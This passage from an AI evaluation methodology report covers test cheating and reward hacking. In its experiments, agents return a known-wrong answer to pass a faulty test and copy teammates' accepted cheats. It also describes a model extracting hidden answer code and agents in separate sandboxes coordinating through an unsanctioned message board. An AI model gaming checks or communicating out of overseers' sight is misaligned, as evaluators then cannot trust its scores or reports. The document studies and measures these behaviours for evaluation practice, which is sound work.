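Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions banned tricks such as writing code for specific test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer.

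Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. In most experiments, the record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 80% of the agents.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record, told that passing code would be accepted | 33% |
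| In a team whose record showed only honest work | 4% |
| In a team whose record showed an accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33% came mainly from the sentence about acceptance rather than from being in a team. Of 68 single agents that received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A small difference between two scaffolds' prompts could therefore look like an effect of organisation.

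Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

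Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Luna's rates are not estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary evaluations, because honest code could never pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The evidence for copying is strong, though, because Vaid assigned agents to conditions that often differed in only one feature of the record.

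Copying matters for comparisons between arrangements because a team has more chances to produce a cheat that its other members can copy. If each agent working alone has a 7% chance of cheating, at least one of 16 independent agents will cheat about 69% of the time. A search that keeps the highest score would favour a team that copied the cheat over one that worked honestly.

AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. How evaluators count runs in which a model cheats can matter more than any choice of scaffold. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's software tests at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

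| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do, while counting them as failures can understate its ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had been closed. Before claiming that a model cannot do a task, the evaluator should close the loophole and run the task again.

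The declared topology can also be wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts often reveal cheating, hidden communication or a broken scaffold that a final score does not. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, then has several people review them before it finalises their scores. Reviewers can also find mistakes that lower a score. When METR (2026) examined runs in which commercial scaffolds had done unexpectedly badly, it found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

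Automated cheat detection needs checking for both false alarms and missed cheats. In Vaid's study, a program flagged possible cheats, and language models that did not know which condition an agent was in read every flagged submission. The models confirmed only 78% of the flags in the first experiment, so Vaid revised the program. In the next six experiments, they confirmed at least 99%. The models also read a random 10% of the unflagged submissions to estimate how many cheats the program had missed.

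Reading every transcript by hand is impractical. AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) notes that an institute generates thousands of them. Teams of agents take more work to review, since a reviewer must follow the messages and shared files as well as each agent's own history. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

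Publishing transcripts lets outsiders look for problems too. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of SWE-bench. After a loophole involving the code's version history was discovered, people could use the benchmark's public logs to measure its effect. NIST suggests that evaluators can share a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private for future tests.

Transcripts may not show a system's full topology, because agents may communicate through channels that the scaffold does not record. An evaluator who reports agents as independent should therefore also block network access between them and check files or services that they could all reach.

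### What a negative result supports

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 configurations and finds no cheating, and every configuration scores below a dangerous level. How strongly this supports the claim that the models can't reach that level depends on which configurations, budgets and tasks the evaluator tested.

If the evaluator drew the 20 configurations at random, and a share q of all possible configurations would reach the dangerous level, the chance that none of the 20 reaches it is (1 − q)²⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 14%, so 20 failures are fairly good evidence against a larger share but not against a smaller one. In the first section's example of 600 configurations, 14% would be about 84, and an attacker needs only one. Real evaluators try configurations they expect to work, which makes their failures more informative, but they may all overlook the same kind of configuration.

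A plateau in the best score is weaker evidence than it seems that a search is complete. If an evaluator draws designs at random from the same pool, each is equally likely to be the best of those tested, so there is a 50% chance that the best one appeared in the first half. A search of 20 designs will therefore show no improvement in the last ten half the time, however much better the untested designs are.

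The same reasoning gives the chance that later users will beat the evaluator. If they try m more designs from the same pool, the chance that one of them beats all n of the evaluator's is

m/(n + m).

After 20 designs, the next one has a 1 in 21 chance of setting a new record, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of the next 180 will. These probabilities don't show the size of the improvement, which might be tiny. They also apply only if later designs are no better on average than earlier ones, but developers learn from earlier designs.

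A more useful check is to record the best design at several points in the search, for example after 5, 10 and 20 attempts, and score each on fresh tasks. Development scores would keep rising through luck alone, as the table of selection errors shows. If scores on the fresh tasks stay flat even after the evaluator adds new kinds of arrangement, such as a manager or a shared workspace, the evaluator has better reason to think that further search would bring little improvement. METR recommends having a second team try to beat the result, which also tests whether the first team overlooked something.

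Evaluators also need to check whether the token budget was large enough. METR plots an agent's score against tokens used and counts any run that has not finished by a given point as a failure. A curve that is still rising near the limit suggests that the agent needed more tokens. A sudden jump at the end is harder to interpret, because agents may rush to submit when they are about to run out. The evaluator can resolve this by repeating the test with a larger budget, as METR did when it gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens. A plateau applies only to the arrangement of agents that produced it. AISI's results with higher caps show that several fresh starts can overtake one long run, so a flat curve for a single agent does not rule out gains from using ten.

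The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. If a configuration solves none of 50 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level, and its rate on other kinds of task could be higher. METR considers its time-horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours because its suite has too few long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, no task required working or competing with other agents, and few penalised a single mistake. A negative result on such a suite is weak evidence that a system would fail in a long operation against people who respond to its actions.

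Even a thorough search covers only the designs known at the time, so the evaluator has to leave a margin for later ones. In METR (2024), this margin covers improvements made by the developer before the next evaluation and by outsiders, particularly if they steal the model's weights. METR roughly estimated such gains using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but those models are too old to use in setting a margin for current ones.

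The choice of margin can decide whether an inability claim holds. Suppose the dangerous level is 60% and the best configuration scores 30% on 50 held-out tasks. Allowing for sampling error, its true rate could be about 41%. In the four larger benchmarks of Kim and colleagues, choosing the best arrangement for each task added about nine points on average to a single agent's score. Adding a nine-point margin brings the total to 50%, so the claim holds. But the largest gain, on financial analysis, was 28 points, and a margin of that size would bring the total to 69%, above the dangerous level. An evaluator who had tested only single agents would have little basis for choosing the nine-point margin over the 28-point one, but one who had already tried several kinds of team could justify a smaller margin, because the held-out score would include some of the gain.

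METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that they believe their margin is sufficient. It also recommends checking the projection later against what people achieved with the model. A developer can repeat this check only if it keeps testing old models with new scaffolds.

### What to report

Common standards do not yet settle these questions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, leaves the design of agent scaffolds to other guidance in its best-practice document. A reader who has to judge an inability claim would need at least the following:

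- every configuration tried, including the failures, with its topology, orchestration policy, prompts, tools and models;
- the kinds of arrangement left out, with a plain statement if the evaluator tested no team;
- the engineering time spent on each configuration;
- the budget for each run and for the whole search, and whether scores were still rising at the limit;
- the number of tasks and runs used to choose the winner, and its score on held-out tasks with an interval;
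- the best held-out score at several stages of the search;
- the number of cheating runs, and the result when they count as failures, count as successes or drop out;
- the channels through which agents could communicate, and how the evaluator checked them;
- the margin allowed for later designs, the evidence behind it, and the date or event that will trigger a new test.
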